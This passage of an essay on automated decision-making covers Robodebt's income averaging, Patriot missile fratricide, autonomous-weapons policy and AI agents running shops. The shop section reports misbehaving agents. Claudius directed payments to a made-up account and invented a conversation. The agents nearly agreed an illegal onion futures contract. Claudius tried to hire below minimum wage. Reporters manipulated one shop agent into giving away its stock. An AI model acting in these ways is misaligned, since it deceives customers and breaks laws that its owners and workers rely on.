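The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through its agency Centrelink and had long compared its records with those of the tax office. The comparisons found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017). Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for more exact pay records. DHS expected the new system to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17.

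A Royal Commission later investigated the scheme. Its overview, which the blog post by barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, reproduces, explains how the system worked:

1. It compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared to DHS.
2. If the two differed, it told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, it divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often a whole tax year.
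4. Wherever this average was high enough to reduce the benefit, it recorded an overpayment and raised a debt.

Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and claims benefits, then earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13 and claims nothing. Over the year she earns an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in total. To keep the sums simple, say the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

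| Each fortnight | Out of work (13 fortnights) | In work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit she was due and received | A$500 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | A$50 | A$50 |
| Apparent error | A$450 too much | A$50 too little |

She has reported her income honestly and received the right amount, but she now appears to owe 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. DHS could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435.

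Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who later challenged her debt in court. According to Austaxpolicy, Amato had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then received a student benefit. The averaging spread her wages over the months when she was studying.

The last row of the table contains another mistake. If the averages were right, the government would also owe the woman A$50 for each fortnight she worked. The statistician Noel Cressie uses a theorem called Jensen's inequality to argue that Robodebt should have produced credits as well as debts. According to the theorem, applying a curved or bent formula to an average usually gives a different answer from averaging the formula's results. Here, the benefit on the woman's average income of A$1,000 is A$50, but her true entitlement averages A$250 a fortnight.

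### Why annual records could not settle a fortnightly question

The benefit rule was exact, and the government had tax records for millions of workers. But if *y*₁ is her income in the first fortnight, *y*₂ her income in the second and so on, her tax record shows only that

*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*₂₆ = 26,000

An annual income total doesn't show how much a person earned in each of the year's 26 fortnights. Someone with a total of A$26,000 could have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, A$2,000 in half of them or all of it in one. Tax records for another million people wouldn't have shown when any of them worked, so a few payslips would have been far more useful.

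In Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, the "automation risk" cell is for decisions with clear goals and sparse data. Robodebt therefore belongs there only if "sparse" includes plentiful data that measure the wrong thing. Whether the data are good enough also depends on the rule. Australia's Family Tax Benefit is based on a family's income for the whole year, so the annual records used for Robodebt suit it well.

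Robodebt arguably failed the other condition too, since the software didn't apply the rule in the Act. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that programmers who turn a written policy into code may change the policy, either by mistake or because the original was vague. In this case the policy was clear, but the available data wasn't enough to apply it. Officials planned from the beginning to substitute averaging, which they could do with the data they had.

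They also had a financial reason to do so. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the savings depended on processing these cases cheaply. Asking employers for fortnightly records would have made the debts more accurate but taken staff time.

### How silence became evidence

An agency that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof, so people had to show that they didn't owe the money. Some had to account for wages from five years earlier, even though DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and sometimes their former employers had gone out of business. DHS also deliberately left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters to make people respond online.

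Many people never replied, and in pilots in 2015 only about 40% made contact. Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. Others replied and confirmed that their annual income was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it.

By 27 January 2017, the system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through it, according to DHS figures in the overview on barnoldlaw. Averaging was meant for cases where better information was missing, but it had become the usual method. It would have been safer to send these cases to staff with the power to obtain pay records, or to drop them.

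Putting a person back in charge would not have been enough, because someone who follows the averaging rule will produce the same false debts as a computer. Glenn reports that DHS staff spent a year applying the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies before the online system was ready. The older checks had worked better because staff looked for evidence of what people had earned in particular fortnights. Automation made the error much larger, since the system was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

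Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that its unemployment agency began using in 2013 to detect fraud. MiDAS could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, then send a questionnaire if the result didn't match the person's claim. If the person didn't answer in time, it could find them guilty of fraud without human review. The agency reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and found that 93% were wrong. Fraud is even harder to establish than the debts in Robodebt, because it depends on what a person intended, and neither a wage record nor an unanswered letter shows that. Robodebt has no comparable error rate, because the government cancelled the averaged debts together instead of working out what each person had owed.

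### What a test on past cases would have shown

DHS could have tested averaging before it sent any letters. Staff had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and had often obtained detailed pay records. Where they had, an analyst could have recalculated each debt from the annual total alone and compared it with the staff's result. The comparison would have quickly shown that averaging assigned debts to honest people with irregular work.

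These old cases would still have made the scheme look better than it was, because staff had picked the ones most likely to involve an overpayment. DHS would also have needed a random sample of the roughly 280,000 discrepancies a year that nobody had investigated. Full pay records for 400 of them would have been enough to estimate the share of false debts to within about five percentage points.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, later analysed government data on people who had earned money while receiving benefits between 2010 and 2019. Austaxpolicy gives the share whose income was stable over a tax year:

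| Payment | Share with stable income |
|---|---|
| Youth payments | Less than 3% |
| Newstart (unemployment) and Austudy (students) | About 5% |
| Parenting payments | 5–10% |

Out of 1,000 Newstart recipients with earnings, then, averaging would have given about 950 the wrong income in at least some fortnights. Averaging assumes steady earnings, which were very rare among the people the scheme was for. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average. Not all of them would have received a false debt, since some of the errors fell in fortnights when they weren't claiming benefits.

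The department ran pilots but launched the full system in September 2016 without properly evaluating them. It should have seen from the low response rate alone that most debts would be based on averages.

The Ombudsman's investigation in 2017 missed the problem. Glenn concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". By that standard, the woman's debt of A$5,850 was accurate, because DHS had only her annual income. Glenn also noted that about 20% of cases ended without a debt after contact with the person, a similar share to that under the manual process. That figure is little help in assessing the debts of people who never replied, who were most exposed to averaging.

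### The law that officials avoided changing

Whether a system is accurate is a separate question from whether anyone has the legal authority to use it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that Robodebt was both inaccurate and unlawful. Parliament could have made averaging legal, but averaging would still have misstated the income of the woman in the example, who had none during the fortnights when she claimed benefits.

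Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the Act. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) identifies further legal faults, including the reversed burden of proof and the lack of any evidence that could properly support a debt.

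A tribunal repeatedly set aside averaged debts, but DHS corrected the individual cases and kept using averaging. It could do so quietly because the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level. When Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, DHS recalculated her debt as zero, which helped it avoid a ruling. That September, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. In November the government settled Amato's case, agreed to a court declaration to the same effect, and announced an end to debts based only on averaging.

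The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) then examined the conduct of six people. It found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corruption. The Ombudsman's office was meant to check the scheme independently, but it depended on information from the officials it was checking.

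### Refunds and two settlements

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Carney gives higher numbers, 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, possibly because they include debts that didn't rest on averaging. In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money it had collected through averaging and cancel what people still supposedly owed.

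Refunds couldn't make up for all the harm, because some people had gone without food and some had killed themselves. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first class action settlement of A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, which gave the claimants grounds to seek more.

Beach approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Most people from whom the government collected money can take a fixed A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment if they lost more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric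 illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments should begin in mid-2028.

Carney puts the total for repayments, cancelled debts and the second settlement at A$2.4 billion. The government had never been entitled to claim much of this money, so the total isn't a straightforward loss. But the scheme failed to produce the promised savings, partly because DHS had to hire many temporary staff to deal with the confusion.

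### Australian rules by late 2026

Two of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) concern automated decisions. The report recommends that the government consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions and a body with the power to audit the systems that make them. Where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear way to seek a review, and outside experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. An expert with access to Robodebt's rules could have spotted the averaging without seeing anyone's personal records.

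By late 2026, Australia still had no general law of this kind for government decisions, unlike Europe and Britain. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation that ended in January 2025, and the government announced in July 2026 that it would develop a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to put the two recommendations into law. It would also require agencies to tell people when they had automated a decision and would let staff override the result. According to Chaney (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own plan.

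Some narrower rules have changed. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts the government's bills, states that a system making administrative decisions under legislation needs express legal authority. Officials proposing a new system that needs this authority must consult the Attorney-General's Department. This makes it harder to avoid asking whether a system has legal authority, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the data fit the rule it applies.

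From 10 December 2026, organisations will have to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make with personal information, according to OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026). But someone who receives a false debt may still have to work out how the program calculated it.

Carney argues that people now have adequate ways to correct individual decisions, but that the reforms do too little to fix faults that affect everyone in a system. Under Robodebt, a person with good payslip records could sometimes successfully challenge a debt, but the government kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

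The government has since proposed automating decisions that depend less on fixed rules. A 2026 bill would allow a computer to determine a disabled person's support needs and access to funding. An article from UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, objects that such decisions have no single right answer and require someone to consider how a disability affects each person's life. Complete pay records would have settled most disputes over Robodebt, but two people with the same diagnosis and income may need very different help.

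## Weapons that choose targets

The Australian government could have asked employers for the pay records it lacked, but an army can't ask its enemy where the enemy's soldiers are. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that reliable data and agreement about goals are both scarce in war, so they expect AI to make armed forces rely more on human judgment.

### Why cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable

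The argument comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, because they use the two together. AI makes predictions easier to produce, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one. If a program searching drone footage picks out 500 suspicious lorries a day instead of 20, officers have 480 more decisions to make about whether to strike. They could avoid those decisions only by writing a rule in advance that covers every lorry.

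Such a rule is hard to write because people disagree about what a war is for and what it permits. A government, its generals and its allies may all disagree about what is allowed when a sniper is firing from an occupied block of flats, and their views may change as the war goes on.

The data are poor because wars are rare, each differs from the last, and both sides hide information and lie. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* adds, drawing on theories of why wars start, that if both sides knew who would win and how much each would lose, they could usually make a deal instead of fighting. The outbreak of a war is therefore evidence that at least one side predicted badly.

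An enemy will also change the problem, much as the adversary steered KataGo into unfamiliar positions. If a program has learned to recognise rocket launchers on army lorries, the enemy could move the launchers to farm lorries, where they would be harder to recognise. It could also park them beside a school, so that officers would face a much harder decision even if the program identified the launchers correctly. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to poison data, spread disinformation and present "more controversial and morally fraught targets".

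They expect this to make wars longer and less decisive, whereas many writers expect AI to make them faster. They also expect junior soldiers to need better judgment, because a corporal who can call on powerful weapons can cause a political crisis. Earlier military technology had a similar effect. Guided weapons let smaller forces do the work of larger ones, but armies needed more elaborate headquarters to direct them.

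### Automation where war resembles peace

Goldfarb and Lindsay make an exception for logistics and administration, which peacetime bureaucracy has already made orderly. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues more generally that AI works where institutions (shared rules, standards and ways of settling disputes) have made a task regular. An online shop can automate its deliveries because addresses follow a standard format, courts enforce contracts, and the customer wants the parcel to arrive. A military depot similarly has part numbers, order forms and an agreed purpose. Lindsay also lists recruitment, medicine and intelligence analysis as promising areas.

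This explains where good data and clear goals come from, which the two conditions alone do not. It also allows for some automation in combat, because doctrine, geography and shared limits on fighting make parts of combat regular.

Even supply work becomes less regular in wartime. A program trained on peacetime orders will underestimate how many tyres a brigade needs once the enemy starts shelling the roads. Lindsay accepts that many routine military tasks will be difficult to automate fully.

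One of Lindsay's reasons for doubt in 2023 was that command requires long chains of reasoning, background knowledge and common sense. AI has since become much better at reasoning, so that part of the argument is dated. But AI that reasons better still can't know facts that the enemy has successfully hidden, or settle what a government wants from a war.

### Defences that fire without approval

For decades, some weapons have been able to fire without a person approving each target. Many warships carry automatic guns, such as the American Phalanx, to destroy incoming missiles just before they hit. On land, the US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

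Missile defence suits automation better than most fighting does. Mistakes are less likely because few aircraft could match a ballistic missile's steep, fast path, and because commanders can sometimes keep their own aircraft out of the area or confine them to known corridors. There may also be only seconds to act, so waiting for a person's approval could mean losing the chance to fire, though this time pressure doesn't make the machine any more accurate.

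Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles from the early 1970s. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when people would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and confusing radar signals. The army introduced it in 1984 with official guidance that units should not use the automatic mode. Crews then used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the army began to trust it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but couldn't persuade the people developing the system and its training.

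### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado on its way back from Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the battery's crew believed they were the target.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, they had several ways of telling a friend from an enemy, and all of them failed:

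| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path | Matched an anti-radiation missile | The criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have |
| Encrypted identification signal | No reply from the aircraft | Its equipment had probably lost power without the crew knowing |
| Unencrypted identification signal | Not available | The battery had not loaded the codes |
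| Wider picture of the airspace | Very limited | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |

The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 radar tracks. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had been trained to fire early and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. The British inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

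The crew launched the missile, so strictly this was not a fully automated decision. But they had little to go on except the system's label and the lack of a reply. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The British inquiry described this crew as fully trained, so even training that meets an official standard may not prepare people to disagree with a machine's output.

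### The launch that nobody intended

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left their computers in automatic mode.

In Hawley's account of the next incident, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that, in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready would fire. The interceptor flew towards the false track and used its own seeker to search for a missile. It found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

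This case comes much closer to full automation, since nobody decided to fire. The standby order was meant to let people prevent a launch, but it also gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to shoot.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth.

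The problem was the number of friendly aircraft. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days those nine missiles shared the sky with some 41,000 coalition flights. Let *M* be the number of real missiles engaged, *F* the number of friendly flights, and *f* the chance that a flight ends with Patriot shooting the aircraft down. Then

share of engagements that hit friends = *fF* / (*M* + *fF*)

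Patriot hit two aircraft in 41,000 flights, so *fF* = 2, and aircraft made up 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18%. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this rate unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two losses would have been 2 of 902 engagements, or 0.2%. An error rate of one in 20,500 flights might therefore look excellent in a test but be far too high for a war with so few missiles.

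The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air defence units shared too little information. It recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over Patriot.

The air force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went further and stopped batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for batteries to get approval. The restriction protected friendly aircraft but largely took Patriot out of the war.

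These incidents fit Goldfarb and Lindsay's warning about clear goals and poor data. Everyone agreed that Patriot should hit missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too general for Iraq and its identification signals were unreliable. People could have known this beforehand from the training exercises and Hawley's 1992 paper, so the explanation doesn't depend on hindsight.

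### Advice about targets and weapons that choose them

Much military AI gives advice. Project Maven, an American programme that Goldfarb and Lindsay mention, began with a tool for processing drone footage. The tool might mark a vehicle and leave an officer to decide whether to attack. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from a research centre in Washington, advises armed forces to consider the scope of such systems, the quality of their data and how people interact with them. It also recommends recording both system flaws and users' mistakes, just as the armed services already record accidents. These records would help show whether officers were checking the advice or mostly accepting it, as the crew in Kuwait did.

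It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a weapon attacked without approval. A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds something to attack. One version might send a picture to an operator and wait for approval, while another that looks the same might attack by itself.

Armed forces have used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and the Gulf, but "semi-autonomous" usually means that a person still chooses the target. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross called autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). According to a news report that month, reproduced in ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed that autonomous weapons had been used on the battlefield.

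Some of this disagreement may come from how autonomous weapons are defined. The UN describes them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The Patriot missile system in automatic mode fits that description and was used in combat in 1991. The current debate is mostly about newer weapons that might search for targets over a wide area or attack people.

### American policy and the UN talks

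The United States does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every target. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials, but supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. These include weapons like Patriot and Phalanx, whose task is narrow and whose operators have little time.

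Such wording can be hard to enforce. Hawley says Patriot had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, he writes, officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A draft text from the 2026 talks, which ThePrint quotes, calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's members failed to start formal negotiations on a binding treaty when they met in Geneva in November. All 128 had to agree, and the United States, Russia and others were opposed. The members instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to write an international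 instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts must now produce a text but any large military power can still block a treaty.

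### Whether a person should have to approve each attack

The ICRC's main argument is that users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. For example, a commander might release a drone at noon over a road full of army lorries, and refugees might fill the road by two o'clock. The law also requires judgments that are hard to specify in advance, such as whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

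Responsibility is another concern, because the laws of war place duties on states and people, not on machines. If a drone kills a family, the commander may blame the manufacturer, who may blame the commander for using it in the wrong place. Requiring human approval would at least identify someone who had to look at the target before the attack. The UN and the ICRC also object in principle to machines selecting people to kill, and called it "a moral red line" in a joint statement in August.

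However, people make the same kinds of mistakes. During the 2003 war, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. Human approval adds little if the person sees only what the machine shows them, and a remote operator can't approve a strike when jamming has cut the link to a drone. Opponents of a treaty can also argue that a commander who releases an indiscriminate weapon may already be breaking the law.

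These objections are strongest for weapons that shoot down missiles, where the target is an object and people may die if there is a delay. They are much weaker for a weapon that targets people, because a soldier can surrender and someone has to recognise it. The joint UN and ICRC appeal provides for differences between autonomous weapons, since it calls for a mixture of bans and restrictions rather than a blanket ban.

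### When there is no time to ask

The speed of an attack may force a military to automate even when its data are poor. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, accepts that people could not cope with many missiles arriving at once. In that case, refusing to automate would let some missiles through.

The computer scientist David Parnas rejected a similar argument in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Supporters said the shield had to be automatic because nobody could react quickly enough. As *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts, Parnas replied that its software could not be trusted. He said engineers wouldn't know what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like until the battle, couldn't test the system realistically, and couldn't repair it during a war lasting 30 to 90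 minutes.

Parnas shows that needing a reliable machine doesn't make one possible. But an unreliable machine may still be better than no defence, depending on what is in the sky. Suppose a human check catches 80% of false alarms but takes so long that 10% of real missiles get through, and that a missile strike does as much harm as the loss of an aircraft. Here are the results for 100 alarms:

| | Real missiles | False alarms | Extra missile strikes caused by checking | Aircraft saved by checking |
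|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet period** | 80 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| **Massed attack** | 99 | 1 | About 10 | About 1 |

Checking is worthwhile in the quiet period and harmful during the massed attack, even though the machine and the operators are the same. A commander could therefore require approval most of the time and switch to automatic fire when a large attack begins. People would still have to judge when to switch. However, the loss of the F-18 shows how easily they can lose track of which mode a weapon is in.

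Speed is a weaker reason to automate attack than defence, because the attacker can often choose the moment. A crew with a missile apparently heading for it has a minute at most to respond, but a drone that has found a parked lorry can usually keep circling while someone checks the target again.

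## A shop run by a language model

A small shop can tolerate many more mistakes than a missile battery, so it is a safer place to automate decisions that nobody has fully specified. In spring 2025, Anthropic put its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. It worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems behave when they work by themselves. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payments.

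### A month in charge of the office fridge

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius was told that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Most of the other instructions were practical details, such as addresses, the machine's capacity, and Andon Labs' hourly charge for physical work.

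Claudius could search the web, keep notes, email suppliers, chat with customers and change prices at the checkout. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler and restocked the fridge. Claudius set prices and granted discounts without anyone's approval, so those decisions were fully automated.

It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that somebody wanted, and it refused to give instructions for making harmful substances. But the shop lost money, for reasons that a human shopkeeper would mostly have avoided:

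- A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.
- Staff started ordering tungsten cubes after one of them asked for a cube as a joke. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
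- It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out.
- Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave some items away.

A discount can wipe out a shop's profit. If Claudius buys an item for $8 and sells it for $10, a 25% discount cuts the price to $7.50, and the shop loses 50 cents on each sale. Claudius offered Anthropic employees a discount of that size, and one of them pointed out that they made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius evidently could follow the argument, since it called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

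On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, as if it were human. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

### A goal that leaves most payoffs unstated

The systems in the earlier cases were trained for the specific decisions they later made. AlphaZero practised Go, Stripe trained Radar on payments, and IDx-DR's developers trained it on photographs of retinas. Claude had learned from a huge amount of text on many subjects, and Anthropic had then trained it to be a helpful assistant, but nobody had trained it to run a shop.

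Its goal was also much less complete than theirs. A bank decides how bad a mistaken refusal is before its software makes any decisions. Claudius was told to make a profit, but its instructions didn't cover whether it could sell at a loss to keep a regular customer, or how much a broken promise to a supplier mattered. While talking with people who wanted free snacks, it had to work out these payoffs for itself thousands of times.

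On a strict reading, this shop meets neither of the two conditions for full automation and belongs with strategy and command in Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, so a model that ran it well would be a counterexample. On a looser reading, the data are plentiful even though none come from this shop, because people have written thoroughly about shopkeeping, including what customers resent and what owners want. The looser reading makes the data condition harder to test, because almost any decision resembles something people have written about.

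The shop also casts doubt on Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's 2018 assumption that only people can work out payoffs. People leave evidence of their payoffs in complaints, reviews, court rulings and advice columns. A model trained on these can often predict what an owner would want, which turns part of judgment into prediction.

A model can't predict everything an owner wants, because owners differ. Anthropic might reasonably have wanted a shop that sold snacks to its staff at cost, as a perk. Claudius's discounts would then have been good decisions. Even if a model can predict what most shop owners want, this owner still has to tell it which kind of shop to run.

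### Better tools and an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results in the second phase. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius also got a web browser, software to track customers, a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect money before placing an order. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London.

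Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them. This made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. Part of the improvement therefore came from people specifying more of the decision in advance, as the two conditions would predict. Anthropic also changed the models and tools in the same period, so nobody can say how large that part was.

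A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after it arrived. But it tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It and Claudius sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

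People still delivered goods and stacked shelves. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before each purchase, and buying stock was therefore not fully automated. People also had to stop the agents from making bad deals. One engineer proposed a contract to buy a lot of onions in January at a price fixed months earlier. Seymour Cash suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents each, with the two sides settling up later if the market price had moved. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire somebody to guard the fridge for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

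Reporters at the Wall Street Journal put a version of the shop through a harsher test. It started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish on its way to financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says the reporters talked it into giving away all its stock. Like KataGo, the agents did much better against ordinary opponents than against people looking for weaknesses.

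### A boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck.

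SFist (2026) reported that Luna had the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work there. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right, as the shop had made no profit by August and was still losing money in September. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* adds that the shop's employees were content.

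In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave the worker warnings and extra training but went no further until Andon Labs told it to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees everyone's pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgment alone.

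The Stockholm café has an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of its first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that by May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on setting up. In November, customers still made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

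The losses are weak evidence about the models' judgment, because plenty of boutiques and cafés with human managers lose money in their first year, and neither business has a matching human-run one to compare it with. The mistake with the eggs and the forgotten attendance policy are better evidence, because an ordinary manager would have avoided both.

### Scores in simulated businesses

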